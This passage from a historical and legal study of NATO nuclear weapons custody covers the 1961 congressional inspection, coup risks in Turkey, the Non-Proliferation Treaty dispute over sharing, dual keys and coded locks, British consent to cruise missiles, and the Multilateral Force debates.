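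Holifield sent a summary of the report to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961. In the covering letter (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961), he drew attention to the risks of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under what he called the "fictional weapons custody system". The subcommittee also seriously doubted that NATO's alert procedures were legal. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it found that American military authorities had made some nuclear agreements with allies outside the recognised legal channels and without telling Congress.

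The inspecting committee saw itself as the champion of civilian control over the weapons, and State Department staff thought that many of its members had found in Europe what they hoped to find. This bias is a reason for caution about their wider judgments, such as their low opinion of Italy's and Turkey's political stability. It matters less for their account of the alert aircraft, because a loaded bomb and a single guard are easy to observe.

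Betts concludes that West Germany had a small nuclear capability of its own in practice, because its pilots could have taken off with the bombs and used them. This weakened American control but did little to reassure the allies. Only a few people outside the military knew about the capability, and Betts finds no sign that it eased European strategists' doubts about the American guarantee.

Many of the subcommittee's proposals were meant to reduce the custodians' dependence on the host. The subcommittee wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host provided. It wanted American vehicles ready to evacuate warheads in an emergency and an independent American means of destroying them. It also proposed printing training manuals in the language of the people who would use the weapons.

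The subcommittee also wanted the government to choose openly what kind of custody it had. It listed six options. The United States could take back complete possession, or return to storing warheads apart from their aircraft and missiles. It could keep the fictional system, or openly share possession with NATO. It could transfer weapons to a NATO force, or to individual allies. Several of these options would have required a change in the law, and the inspectors wanted Congress to debate the choice publicly.

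Kennedy temporarily halted further deployments to allied forces. Holifield recalled in a later session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with General Lemnitzer that the subcommittee had also recommended electronic devices, an idea that led to the coded lock. By 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that officials briefed senior members of Congress on the decision that day.

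### Custody when the host is unstable

The inspectors had a recent example of a "colonels revolution" in Turkey. On 27 May 1960 two small groups of junior officers, one in Istanbul and one in Ankara, seized government offices and communications centres at about three in the morning. The Istanbul group finished first and could not reach the Ankara group. Its members did not know whether their partners had failed or betrayed them, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Let's Talk Turkey* (2022). The United States had begun deploying nuclear bombs and short-range Honest John missiles in Turkey only a year earlier.

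Later that year, members of the Joint Committee's staff told the State Department that they saw a "real threat in Turkey", because officers who staged a coup there might also take some of the American weapons, which the staff thought were poorly guarded. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes this from a record of the conversation. The record is good evidence of what the staff feared, but it doesn't show that the plotters tried to take a weapon. If the plotters themselves could not tell who was in charge during the coup, an American custodian might not know which Turkish officers on his base represented the government, and more guards would not solve that problem.

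The committee's inspectors opposed plans to build five sites in Turkey for 15 Jupiter missiles, partly because they considered the country unstable. They suggested missile submarines instead, which would not have needed a host country, but the Jupiters still went to Turkey.

In July 1974 Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American nuclear weapons, came close to war. The Greek military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Later accounts describe the Americans taking bombs off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and returning them to storage. This would have been a sensible precaution, since a bomb already under an aircraft is the easiest to seize. But these accounts deserve more caution than the declassified papers from 1960 and 1961, and removing the bombs would not show that either government had tried to seize one.

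The 1974 crisis was a harder test of the custody rules than a coup. The rules were designed for a host and a United States that faced the same enemy. In 1974, the custodians might have had to keep American weapons from Greece or Turkey if either wanted to use them, or threaten to use them, against the other. Moving the bombs to storage would have helped, but the storage sites were also in Greece and Turkey.

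Incirlik was the next case to attract wide attention, after part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan's government on 15 July 2016. The authorities cut the base's outside power and closed the airspace around it, and they later arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters. American troops continued to guard the bombs. No public evidence shows that the plotters or the government tried to enter the vaults.

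The claims that followed were about what might have happened. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called it an "unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control of about 50 bombs there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The institute wanted all American bombs withdrawn from Europe. Steve Andreasen, a former White House official, wrote that the security of the weapons could change "literally overnight". Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution, a California research institute, replied that nobody could use them without the codes. Seed Daily reported both views.

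Andreasen and Schake can both be right. A Turkish force that took over the vaults would have ended American custody immediately, because the Americans could no longer have denied it access to the bombs. If the coded locks worked, the United States would still have had negative control, because the force could not have used the bombs right away. But the government holding the bombs would have had nuclear material, something to bargain with and time to work on the locks.

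Kristensen and colleagues mention later reports that the Pentagon had reviewed plans to remove the bombs from Turkey. In July 2023 senior American air force officials visited Incirlik to discuss its "surety mission", which strongly suggested that weapons were still there. The current estimate of 20–30 bombs is lower than the Stimson Center's 2016 figure of 50. This does not show that the coup attempt led to a withdrawal, since neither government publishes the number.

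### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In these crises the United States wanted to keep its bombs. In a war it might choose to hand some to allied crews, and governments have disagreed for decades about whether that would be legal.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, each of them promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, "or control over such weapons", to anyone, directly or indirectly. It also promises not to help a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive such a transfer and not to make or acquire nuclear weapons themselves.

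The United States explained its reading of these articles in a document that it gave the Soviet Union on 28 April 1967. The international lawyer Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, quotes the central passages. Applied to the bombs at Kleine Brogel, the argument has five steps:

1. The treaty forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and of control over them. It does not regulate other kinds of nuclear cooperation.
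2. The bombs remain in American possession and under American control, so keeping them in Belgium transfers nothing.
3. Training Belgian crews and discussing nuclear plans with Belgium transfer nothing either, as long as the United States keeps the weapons and the control.
4. A transfer would take place only after a decision to go to war.
5. At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling", so it would not forbid the transfer.

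If every step of the argument is sound, the United States can prepare a Belgian squadron in peacetime and give it a nuclear bomb in wartime without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### Whether anything is transferred in peacetime

Critics argue that stationing a bomb abroad does involve a transfer. One ordinary meaning of "transfer" is to move something from one place to another, and the United States has moved bombs to Belgium. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also mentions weapons and control separately, which suggests that moving a weapon might be enough even if the United States keeps control of it. A strict reading would also suit the treaty's purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

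The American reading has support too. "Transfer" can also mean handing over possession or control, and the United States gives up neither in peacetime. The drafters may have mentioned control separately to cover a state that handed over launch authority without moving any weapons. And if proliferation means that more governments can use nuclear weapons, stationing them under American guard does not cause it. Hood concludes that the text alone cannot settle the matter.

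She reaches the same conclusion about allied planning. If control means power over the weapons, the Nuclear Planning Group does not give it to Belgium, which cannot make the US president release a bomb or stop a US submarine from firing a missile. But "control" can also mean a restraining influence, which allies have sometimes had, so the word can support either side's argument.

The negotiations explain some of this ambiguity. Between 1965 and early 1967, a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva considered several versions of the ban. Britain's delegate said that proliferation occurs when a state can fire nuclear weapons "without the explicit and concurrent decision of a nuclear weapon state". By that definition, a Belgian aircraft could lawfully carry an American bomb even in war, because the US president would have agreed to the strike. The Soviet Union rejected shared ownership of nuclear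 weapons and giving other states' soldiers any access to them, but its proposals did not rule out stationing them abroad under a nuclear power's command. India, Burma and several other countries wanted a ban with no exceptions for alliances.

The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the wording between themselves. The Americans gave up plans for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force but insisted on keeping the existing sharing arrangements. They looked for wording that the Soviet Union could accept without openly approving those arrangements. After the two powers presented the text in August 1967, the committee's records contain no discussion of handing bombs to allies in war.

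#### What the negotiators knew

NATO and its members reply to critics that the treaty could not have been meant to ban the sharing arrangements, because they already existed and were known when it was negotiated. Kristensen and colleagues support much of this account. They report that Soviet negotiators said in 1966 that they were not concerned about allied consultation, planning and training. The Americans promised never to give up their veto over the launch of their own weapons. The two governments then wrote Articles I and II together, so that NATO could keep its arrangements and West Germany would not gain control of nuclear weapons.

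The record is less clear about whether the Soviet Union accepted the whole American interpretation, including the part about war. In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told the US defence secretary that the Soviet Union had been unwilling to explicitly endorse NATO's deployments. The Americans had warned it that officially opposing their interpretation would cause "a very serious problem". Under international law, a state that stays silent when it ought to object can be taken to have agreed. But Katzenbach wrote that the Soviet Union could not be expected to be bound by another country's interpretation.

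Other governments knew even less. The United States shared its interpretation of the treaty with its NATO allies and apparently with some important delegations in Geneva, but Hood finds no evidence that the full committee ever discussed it. The American government published the interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about it, and that letting other states use nuclear weapons in war went against Sweden's reasons for joining.

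NATO's reply is therefore stronger for stationing and training than for wartime transfer. India complained during the negotiations that the text did not deal with stationing weapons abroad or training foreign soldiers to use them. Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage soon after the treaty opened for signature. Governments could see this gap, but far fewer could have known that the United States expected the treaty's ban on transfer to stop applying in a war.

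#### Whether the treaty lapses in war

The claim that the outbreak of war releases members from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the weakest step in the American argument. No article of the treaty makes an exception for war. Article X lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but requires three months' notice. That procedure would be odd if war released members automatically. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, also concluded in non-binding draft articles that armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty.

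Hood also cites the declaration from the 1985 review conference, in which the treaty's members agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". She treats this as an agreement that the articles apply in wartime. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because the phrase describes the aim of preventing proliferation and the declaration does not mention wartime release. A NATO government could have accepted the wording while maintaining that an American-authorised strike is not proliferation. Her argument from the treaty's text, particularly the withdrawal clause, is stronger.

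The American formula also lifts the treaty's restriction on transfers earlier than the military plan requires, when governments decide to go to war. A war could begin with weeks of conventional fighting, during which the president might keep every bomb locked in its vault. Under the formula, the bombs would stay in American custody during those weeks only because the United States chose to keep them there or because its own law required it.

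If the claim about war fails, NATO could still use the British definition to argue that a strike authorised by the president never gives the ally control. But Article I forbids transferring weapons as well as control over them, and it would be hard to argue that a bomb had not been transferred when a Belgian crew was carrying it to the target on a Belgian aircraft.

#### Fifty years of review conferences

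The treaty's members meet every few years to review it, but they have not resolved the dispute. In 1975 their final document stated that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, when the United States and the Soviet Union openly kept nuclear weapons in other countries. That statement helps NATO's case, although Yugoslavia objected that the document did not reflect the conference's deliberations. In 1985 Peru pointed to arrangements that might transfer control in a war, while Sri Lanka considered it a breach simply to station the weapons in another country. In 1995 Germany answered such criticism by saying that the Americans had always kept command and control of the weapons on German territory.

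The opposition later became more organised. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called nuclear sharing "a clear violation" of both articles. China called it nuclear proliferation. Russia had called NATO's arrangements a "blatant violation" in 2015 and objected again in 2022. In 2023 President Putin announced similar arrangements with Belarus. He pointed out that the Americans had done the same for decades and said Russia would do so "without violating our obligations".

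Russia's change of practice makes its protests harder to take at face value, but it doesn't strengthen NATO's legal case. It also shows why the claim that war removes the ban is risky for NATO. If the ban no longer applies to the United States and Belgium, it presumably no longer applies to Russia and Belarus either.

Hood suggests that opponents should rely instead on Article VI, which requires all parties to the treaty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In her view, sharing did not breach this duty in 1968 but does now, after continuing for decades. This argument avoids the ambiguity of "transfer" and "control", but Article VI sets no timetable and doesn't mention sharing, so NATO can claim to be pursuing disarmament by other steps.

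### When custody ends

The custodians lose physical control of the bomb at a particular point in the mission, though lawyers can disagree about when the treaty stops applying. Under the 1957 plan, NATO would take control of the weapons once the United States released them.

At Kleine Brogel, the Belgians would depend on the Americans to hand over the bomb and unlock it. Once the F-16 had taken off with the unlocked bomb, the pilot would need nothing more from the Americans. An American commander could use NATO channels to order the aircraft back, and Washington could appeal to the Belgian government, but no American would be aboard to enforce the order. No public account suggests that the United States could relock the bomb from the ground.

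The two governments' positions are then almost reversed. Belgium can still recall its pilot, although he could disobey. The United States, which had the stronger veto while the bomb was in the vault, can no longer be sure of stopping its weapon. A promise by Belgium to use the bomb only against an agreed target would still bind it legally and politically, but would not physically prevent the pilot from choosing another target.

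Some features of the mission limit the danger. The president would release particular weapons for a particular strike, and the United States would still control the rest. The two governments would be fighting on the same side at the time. The flight would last hours at most, and by the end the pilot would have either used the bomb or brought it back to a base where custodians could lock it up again.

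Split custody therefore protects each government's veto up to release. After that, whoever holds the usable weapon can decide what to do with it, and the other government must rely on the holder's promises. The German aircraft the inspectors saw in 1960 had nearly reached this point without a release order. Their pilots already had bombs they could probably have used, and the American veto depended on a guard beside the runway.

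## Keys, coded locks, aircraft and promises as forms of consent

The guard beside the runway in 1960 was supposed to make American consent necessary, but he probably could not have. NATO governments have also relied on physical keys, coded locks, control of the aircraft and promises. These methods do not protect both governments equally, and one that secures the American veto may do nothing for the host country's.

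### Physical keys

Britain had the best-documented dual-key system, which worked only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated American Thor missiles, eventually 60, at bases in England. Each had a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead of 1.44 megatons, about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. An agreement of February 1958 made their launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the keys were meant to guarantee this.

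The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead. The American officer took orders from the US Strategic Air Command, while the British crew took theirs from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command. Neither side had to take the other's word that both governments had agreed. Time magazine described press photographs of an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, and of the switch they fitted, marked "War" and "Peace".

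The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the Thor missiles. Preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath or 24 hours with them at the main Thor bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. This argument prevailed in May 1960, and the warheads were fitted to the missiles. A paper for Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, warned that American control would then amount to holding one of the firing keys. Britain held the other, so it could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

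The American key was not very secure. The congressman's visit in 1959 showed that one British officer could hold both keys, which defeats the system even if the locks work perfectly. (This evidence is second-hand, since Betts takes it from Feaver's history of nuclear custody.) In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around dual control was "a game we all played", apparently to expose its weaknesses.

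A further fault became public only in 1983, when David Owen, a former foreign secretary, described it to the House of Commons (Hansard, *Cruise Missiles*). In 1962 an RAF technician servicing an inert missile had found that a British key turned the American lock. A check of the other missiles found one more lock with the same fault, and the operators replaced them all. Owen said that one person still could not have launched a missile, because the British key had to stay in place while the American key went in, five people were normally in the control trailer, and a technician 150 to 200 yards away had to work valves by hand before the missile could be fuelled.

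These safeguards protected the British veto much better than the American one. The technician and four of the five people in the trailer were British. An American could therefore do nothing alone, but a British crew acting together had only one American to overcome. Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto. They are less sure about the American veto, and think British crews might have been able to arm their missiles in a crisis.

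The keys also controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. American officers in Britain would have known, but there is no sign that leaders in Washington did. The American key gave the United States no say over this step, which the Soviet Union might have seen as preparation for an attack.

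The 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey also had dual keys, but they came under SACEUR instead of a separate bilateral command. During the same crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers worried that someone might fire the missiles in Turkey without authorization. The British prime minister's office did not know whether Turks or Americans manned them and wrote to Washington to ask.

### Coded locks

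By then Kennedy had ordered another safeguard, coded locks. According to the National Security Archive, the halt he ordered after the inspectors' report lasted until plans for these locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

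A coded lock stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right number. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described the available equipment in a memorandum attached to the order. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would have an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset code. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with this lock, so as a stopgap, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and the Americans would keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents.

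Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, in order of technical difficulty:

1. To stop a "psychotic" individual from using a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. To make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner expected the locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by the troops holding the weapons. His review did not cover the legal and political questions. The locks could not fully achieve the fourth aim, because captors might find a way around them. Fully achieving it would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it, and he recommended research on this.

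Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes for fitting locks to nuclear weapons. It would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected it to be finished in August 1964. Fitting locks only to the Jupiters and the bombs for allied alert aircraft would have cost about $3 million and taken until June 1963. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over other projects. The wider programme also restrained American officers, who would need a code from their superiors just as an allied crew would.

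The locks put a barrier in the weapon itself, so a German pilot who got past the sentry would also have needed a code that the Americans had not given him.

The strength of this barrier depends on who holds the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian at the site. Giving it to the custodian would keep the weapons as ready for use as before, but anyone who overpowered him might also get the code. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters reduces that risk, but a broken communications link could then make the weapon useless when the president wanted it. Wiesner thought this problem manageable because headquarters could send the code by any channel that could carry an order to fire.

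According to Kristensen and colleagues, the most modern locks use codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They also repeat a claim by the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair that the code was "00000000" until 1977. Blair's account appears to concern Minuteman missiles in the United States, so it is weak evidence about bombs in Europe. If true, it still shows that a lock adds almost no protection when everyone knows the code.

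Only the United States holds the codes for the bombs in Europe. Belgium has no code to withhold, so the locks at Kleine Brogel protect only the American veto. A lock could protect both governments' vetoes only if it required a separate code from each.

### Aircraft and crews

Belgium has its own veto because it can keep its F-16s on the ground. This veto needs no special equipment, and the United States cannot remove it by changing a code.

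Since the late 1980s, NATO has brought the bombs closer to these aircraft without giving the host custody of them. Before that, crews kept bombs on alert aircraft or in guarded storage areas on or near the base. A large team needed several hours to fetch and load a stored bomb, and this activity could reveal that the base was preparing for nuclear war.

The newer storage vaults are in the concrete floor of the aircraft shelter. A lift raises the bombs, and a few people can load one within minutes. At Kleine Brogel, an American bomb can be a few metres below a Belgian F-16 while American troops control the vault and Belgian officers control the aircraft. Sensors and alarms protect the vault, and the storage system includes the software needed to unlock the weapons. This arrangement restores the separation that Congress expected in 1958, without most of the delay that had made air forces abandon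 it.

The host's veto covers only its own aircraft, and recent construction may make it easier to move the bombs elsewhere. Kleine Brogel and Volkel have new parking areas for the C-17, the only transport aircraft authorised to move the US Air Force's nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think the one at Volkel is probably meant to help move bombs on and off the base quickly. A C-17 would still need the host's runway, so a determined government could try to stop the bombs from leaving. But that would mean confronting American troops over American weapons, a much bigger step than refusing to fly its own aircraft.

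A crew from the host country could also disobey orders and take off, but it would have no usable bomb unless the Americans had supplied and unlocked one.

### Promises

Britain had no key or crew to withhold when American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common, a base west of London, in late 1983. NATO had decided in December 1979 to deploy 464 of these missiles in five countries, and 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany, to counter new Soviet missiles. It had also offered to negotiate an agreement that would make the deployment unnecessary. Britain accepted 160 cruise missiles, which the United States would own and operate.

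British consent depended on an understanding that Prime Minister Clement Attlee and President Harry Truman reached in 1951. A 1952 communiqué said that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of circumstances at the time".

William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who had helped found the Social Democratic Party, challenged this arrangement in a Commons debate on 7 February 1983 (Hansard 1983). He supported NATO's 1979 decision, but he wanted no one to be able to launch a missile or arm its warhead until American and British personnel had carried out separate orders from the president and the prime minister. He pointed out that the 1952 wording covered the use of bases, while the Thor agreement had explicitly covered the launch. David Penhaligon, a Liberal MP, argued that a "maverick President"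 could fire the cruise missiles whatever Britain said, and that the prime minister needed a physical "No".

Rodgers also said the Thor keys were based on the coded lock, but Twigge and Scott say the Thors never had one. The mistake does not affect his distinction between using a base and launching a missile.

Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, replied that the understanding required a joint decision, not just consultation. He said every new prime minister and president had reaffirmed it, but he would not explain how it worked. In 1979 the United States had been willing to provide a dual-key system if Britain bought the missiles and supplied the crews. Blaker said this would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds and required well over 1,000 extra servicemen. A few weeks later Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years, in an exchange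 recorded in Hansard as *Cruise Missiles*.

The two sides were partly using "dual key" in different senses. Blaker applied it to any arrangement in which one country owned and operated the delivery system and another controlled the warhead, even without physical locks. British artillery in Germany worked this way with American warheads. The £1 billion was therefore the price of owning and running the whole missile force, while Rodgers was asking for a British key to American missiles. When Rodgers asked whether the Americans still insisted on a purchase, Blaker said the government had not discussed this with them because it was satisfied with the existing arrangements.

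On 8 March Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and senior ministers discussed the issue in secret. Their minutes, the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), record several reasons for refusing a dual key, but cost is not among them. The ministers feared that a missile needing two governments' consent would deter the Soviet Union less. They also thought that asking for a key would suggest Britain now wanted to restrain the United States, when the missiles were supposed to tie the Americans more closely to Europe's defence. If the Americans concluded that Britain had lost confidence in them, cooperation on Trident, Britain's future submarine missile, might suffer.

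Ministers thought that a British request for a key might also bring down the whole NATO decision. Italy would then have asked for one too. West Germany, for reasons of domestic politics, could not accept even an indirect share in controlling missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, and it had agreed to host them only if another European country did so on similar terms.

Denzil Davies, a Labour MP, asked Heseltine whether a real British veto would defeat the purpose of having missiles that the Soviet Union believed were under American control. The argument about deterrence was awkward for the government, because a promise as firm as a key should weaken deterrence just as much. The government's position makes sense only if Soviet leaders trusted the American promise less than British ministers did, or if an open request for a key would have done more damage than the key itself.

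The minutes also show how two governments can read the same promise differently. The week before, Heseltine had told the Commons that the missiles could not leave their bases without the prime minister's agreement. But ministers noted that SACEUR could disperse them without political agreement if a nuclear attack appeared imminent. British officials wanted a rule on dispersal in the Murphy–Dean Agreement, the secret document that set out the joint-decision procedures. The Americans objected that moving the missiles protected them from attack and was a matter for commanders. Thatcher told officials to keep pressing for joint decisions on dispersal, but to accept an exception for emergencies.

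Ministers looked for ways to strengthen the promise without asking for a key. Heseltine proposed adding about 200 RAF guards to the 220 already agreed. The guards would accompany the missiles wherever they went. According to the minutes, the Americans could not in practice deploy the missiles without the RAF's active cooperation. Ministers also considered sending the prime minister's assent to the base through a separate British channel, so that an order to fire would not be valid without it. This would have resembled the two chains of command for Thor, but no lock would have stopped an American crew that ignored the rule.

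On 31 October 1983 the Commons backed the NATO decision by a majority of 144, as Heseltine recalled two weeks later (Hansard, 1983). The missiles went into service without a British key, and no president ever had to decide whether to keep the promise about launching them.

### A veto in the device or in a promise

| Form of consent | Who can stop use | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
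| Physical keys on Thor | Britain and the United States | Separate keys and separate orders | One person gets both keys, a lock is faulty, or one side overpowers the other |
| Coded lock on a bomb | The United States | The weapon will not arm without the code | Captors obtain the code or bypass the lock |
| Allied aircraft and crew | The host, for its own aircraft | The host's command over its squadron | The United States uses another weapon or aircraft, or a crew disobeys |
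| Joint decision on cruise missiles | Britain, if the United States keeps its word | The political cost of breaking the promise, and perhaps British guards | The president ignores the promise, or the governments disagree about what it covers |

Keys and codes build the veto into the device. If they work, the holder of the weapon cannot use it without the other government's key or code, even if the holder decides to break the agreement. A promise protects the other government only if the holder still chooses to keep it in a crisis. No lock enforces the host's control of its aircraft, but that control doesn't depend on American goodwill, because the United States cannot make a Belgian crew fly.

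Another advantage of a device is that people can test it before a crisis. The RAF technician found the faulty Thor lock during routine servicing, and the operators replaced it before anyone misused it. Britain could rehearse the procedures for a joint decision on cruise missiles, but it could not test whether a president would follow them when he wanted to fire.

A promise can cover more weapons than a key, however. The 1952 understanding applied to both American bombers and cruise missiles in Britain, while a key would have controlled only the missiles. Neither would have covered weapons based elsewhere. Ministers noted in March 1983 that the president could use those weapons if he expected Britain to refuse.

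The day after the Commons vote, the Labour MP Bryan Gould asked what Britain had to lose by demanding a dual key, even if the Americans were entirely trustworthy (Hansard, 1983). The government's answer, already recorded in the secret minutes, was that the demand itself would damage trust between the two countries.

That cost depends partly on when a government asks. Britain negotiated the Thor keys before the missiles arrived, when Sputnik had made the United States eager to deploy them. By March 1983, Britain had already turned down a dual-key system, the missiles were due within months, and other allies had made plans that depended on the deployment's terms.

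## Joint control by more than two governments

Each of the earlier arrangements used keys, locks or promises to divide control between the United States and one ally. In the early 1960s American officials proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear missile ships that several NATO countries would own, pay for and crew together. The allies discussed it for about three years without settling whose consent would be required to fire the missiles.

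### A fleet with many owners

President Eisenhower and General Norstad had hoped to make NATO itself "the fourth atomic power". In 1960, according to Betts, officials considered giving the North Atlantic Council control of 300 Polaris ballistic missiles, which the United States had developed for its submarines. President Kennedy was less enthusiastic. He endorsed a multilateral force in a speech in Ottawa in May 1961 but, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*, saw no urgent military need for it. The force's strongest supporters were in the State Department, while Pentagon officials were sceptical.

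The plan gained momentum in December 1962, when Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau. Article 6 of their agreement would bring existing national nuclear forces under NATO, and Article 8 called for a new multilateral force. Kennedy chose Livingston Merchant to lead the negotiations (*Statement by the President on the Proposed Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force*, 1963). Three years earlier, Merchant had defended the plan to put Genie rockets on British fighters. In January 1963, France declined to take part, and it stayed out of the later talks, according to a chronology from the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018).

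By March 1963 the Americans had in mind about 200 Polaris missiles on surface ships, probably redesigned cargo vessels. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said that either NATO or a consortium of the participants would own the ships and missiles. The force is usually described as 25 ships with eight missiles each. An MLF ship would have had no single owner that could withdraw it. By contrast, the British bombers and American submarines assigned to NATO would have kept national crews, and either government could have withdrawn its own if it believed its supreme national interests required it.

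Merchant estimated that eight submarines would cost $1.8 billion and 25 surface ships slightly more. He preferred the surface ships because they would be available sooner, needed less training and could be built in Europe. But they are easier to find and sink, and the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told Kennedy that the European public considered them second-rate. Kennedy had raised the possibility of starting with surface ships and adding submarines later, and Adenauer suggested that German and American experts examine what this would mean militarily and financially.

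The MLF would also have changed the custody rules. In February 1963 Kennedy learned that it would require new American legislation on warheads, even if the United States kept a veto over firing. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, the planners wanted the United States to exercise control "at the summit", as the other members would, rather than through American custodians at every stage. Kennedy at first preferred to leave the law unchanged, but Merchant and Gerard Smith, another State Department official working on the plan, argued that allies would find the MLF much less attractive if existing custody practices continued.

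The MLF's members would have owned every part together, whereas at Kleine Brogel each government holds a part that the other lacks. The American veto in the MLF would have rested mainly on a voting rule.

### The mixed-crew trial

Critics doubted that sailors from several countries could even run a warship together. Field Marshal Montgomery, a leading British general of the Second World War, called the idea "utter and complete poppycock" in the House of Lords.

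In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*, dated 13 July 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy (1963), passed on the president's request for a study of an experimental ship with a mixed crew. The US Navy chose a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Biddle*, which it renamed the USS *Claude V. Ricketts* in June 1964. The trial ran from that month until the end of 1965.

About half the crew came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The rest were ten American officers and 164 American sailors. The captain and his deputy were American, and everyone worked in English. An Italian officer might be in charge of the bridge, with a Dutch assistant and a German at the helm. Sailors slept alongside the people they worked with, whatever their nationality. The captain handled discipline with the senior officer from the offender's country. According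 to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, no nation was supposed to supply more than 40 per cent of any department. That limit cannot have applied strictly to the Americans if they made up half the crew.

The secretary of the navy, Paul Nitze, judged that the trial had achieved its objective. The trial is good evidence that Montgomery was wrong about running the ship. But the destroyer had an American captain who answered to one government, and it carried no Polaris missiles, so the trial could not show how a crew would behave if its members' governments disagreed about whether to fire.

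### Who could fire the missiles

At a White House meeting in February 1963, Kennedy wondered whether the MLF could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for giving it up. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that his advisers disagreed about how much the veto mattered.

One possibility was to give every participating government a veto. This would reassure countries that feared being dragged into a nuclear war, but it might leave the fleet unable to fire. Kennedy had recently spoken publicly about the difficulty of polling 15 nations at a moment of peril, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*. An ally that feared American abandonment would also be worse off in one respect, because it would depend on the consent of several governments instead of one.

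Supporters of unanimity thought this objection overlooked what the allies wanted. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, told Kennedy that the Germans did not trust the British, French or Italians and mainly wanted to tie the United States to themselves. Smith (1963) made a similar case in *Dictabelt From Mr Smith*, notes dictated that March. He saw the American veto as insurance that the United States would stay involved in Europe, and expected pressure to push the Americans out if they gave it up. He also proposed requiring unanimity only for the decision to fire. Fewer members would have to agree on production, deployment and targeting, and members could reconsider the firing rule after gaining experience.

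The West German government wanted a firmer prospect of change. In a letter of 4 April 1963, included in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* (1963), Adenauer proposed that decisions be unanimous for a transitional period and made by majority after some years. He argued that the public had to see the MLF as genuine European participation in nuclear responsibilities. But he conceded that firing against American wishes would be "problematic", because the MLF would probably need the support of America's much larger strategic forces.

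Majority rule without an American veto would in effect have spread nuclear weapons, because several non-nuclear countries could together have started a nuclear war over American objections. Kennedy also thought that giving up the veto would mean acknowledging that European and American interests differed. President Johnson took a similar position in December 1964. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) required American consent to any firing, but allowed for reconsideration if the major European nations achieved full political unity under an authority that could make nuclear decisions. Even then, changing the MLF's charter would need unanimous approval. Nobody expected Europe to unite soon, but this "European clause" was an answer to those who saw majority rule as proliferation, since a politically united Europe could be one nuclear power rather than several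 countries sharing control of the weapons.

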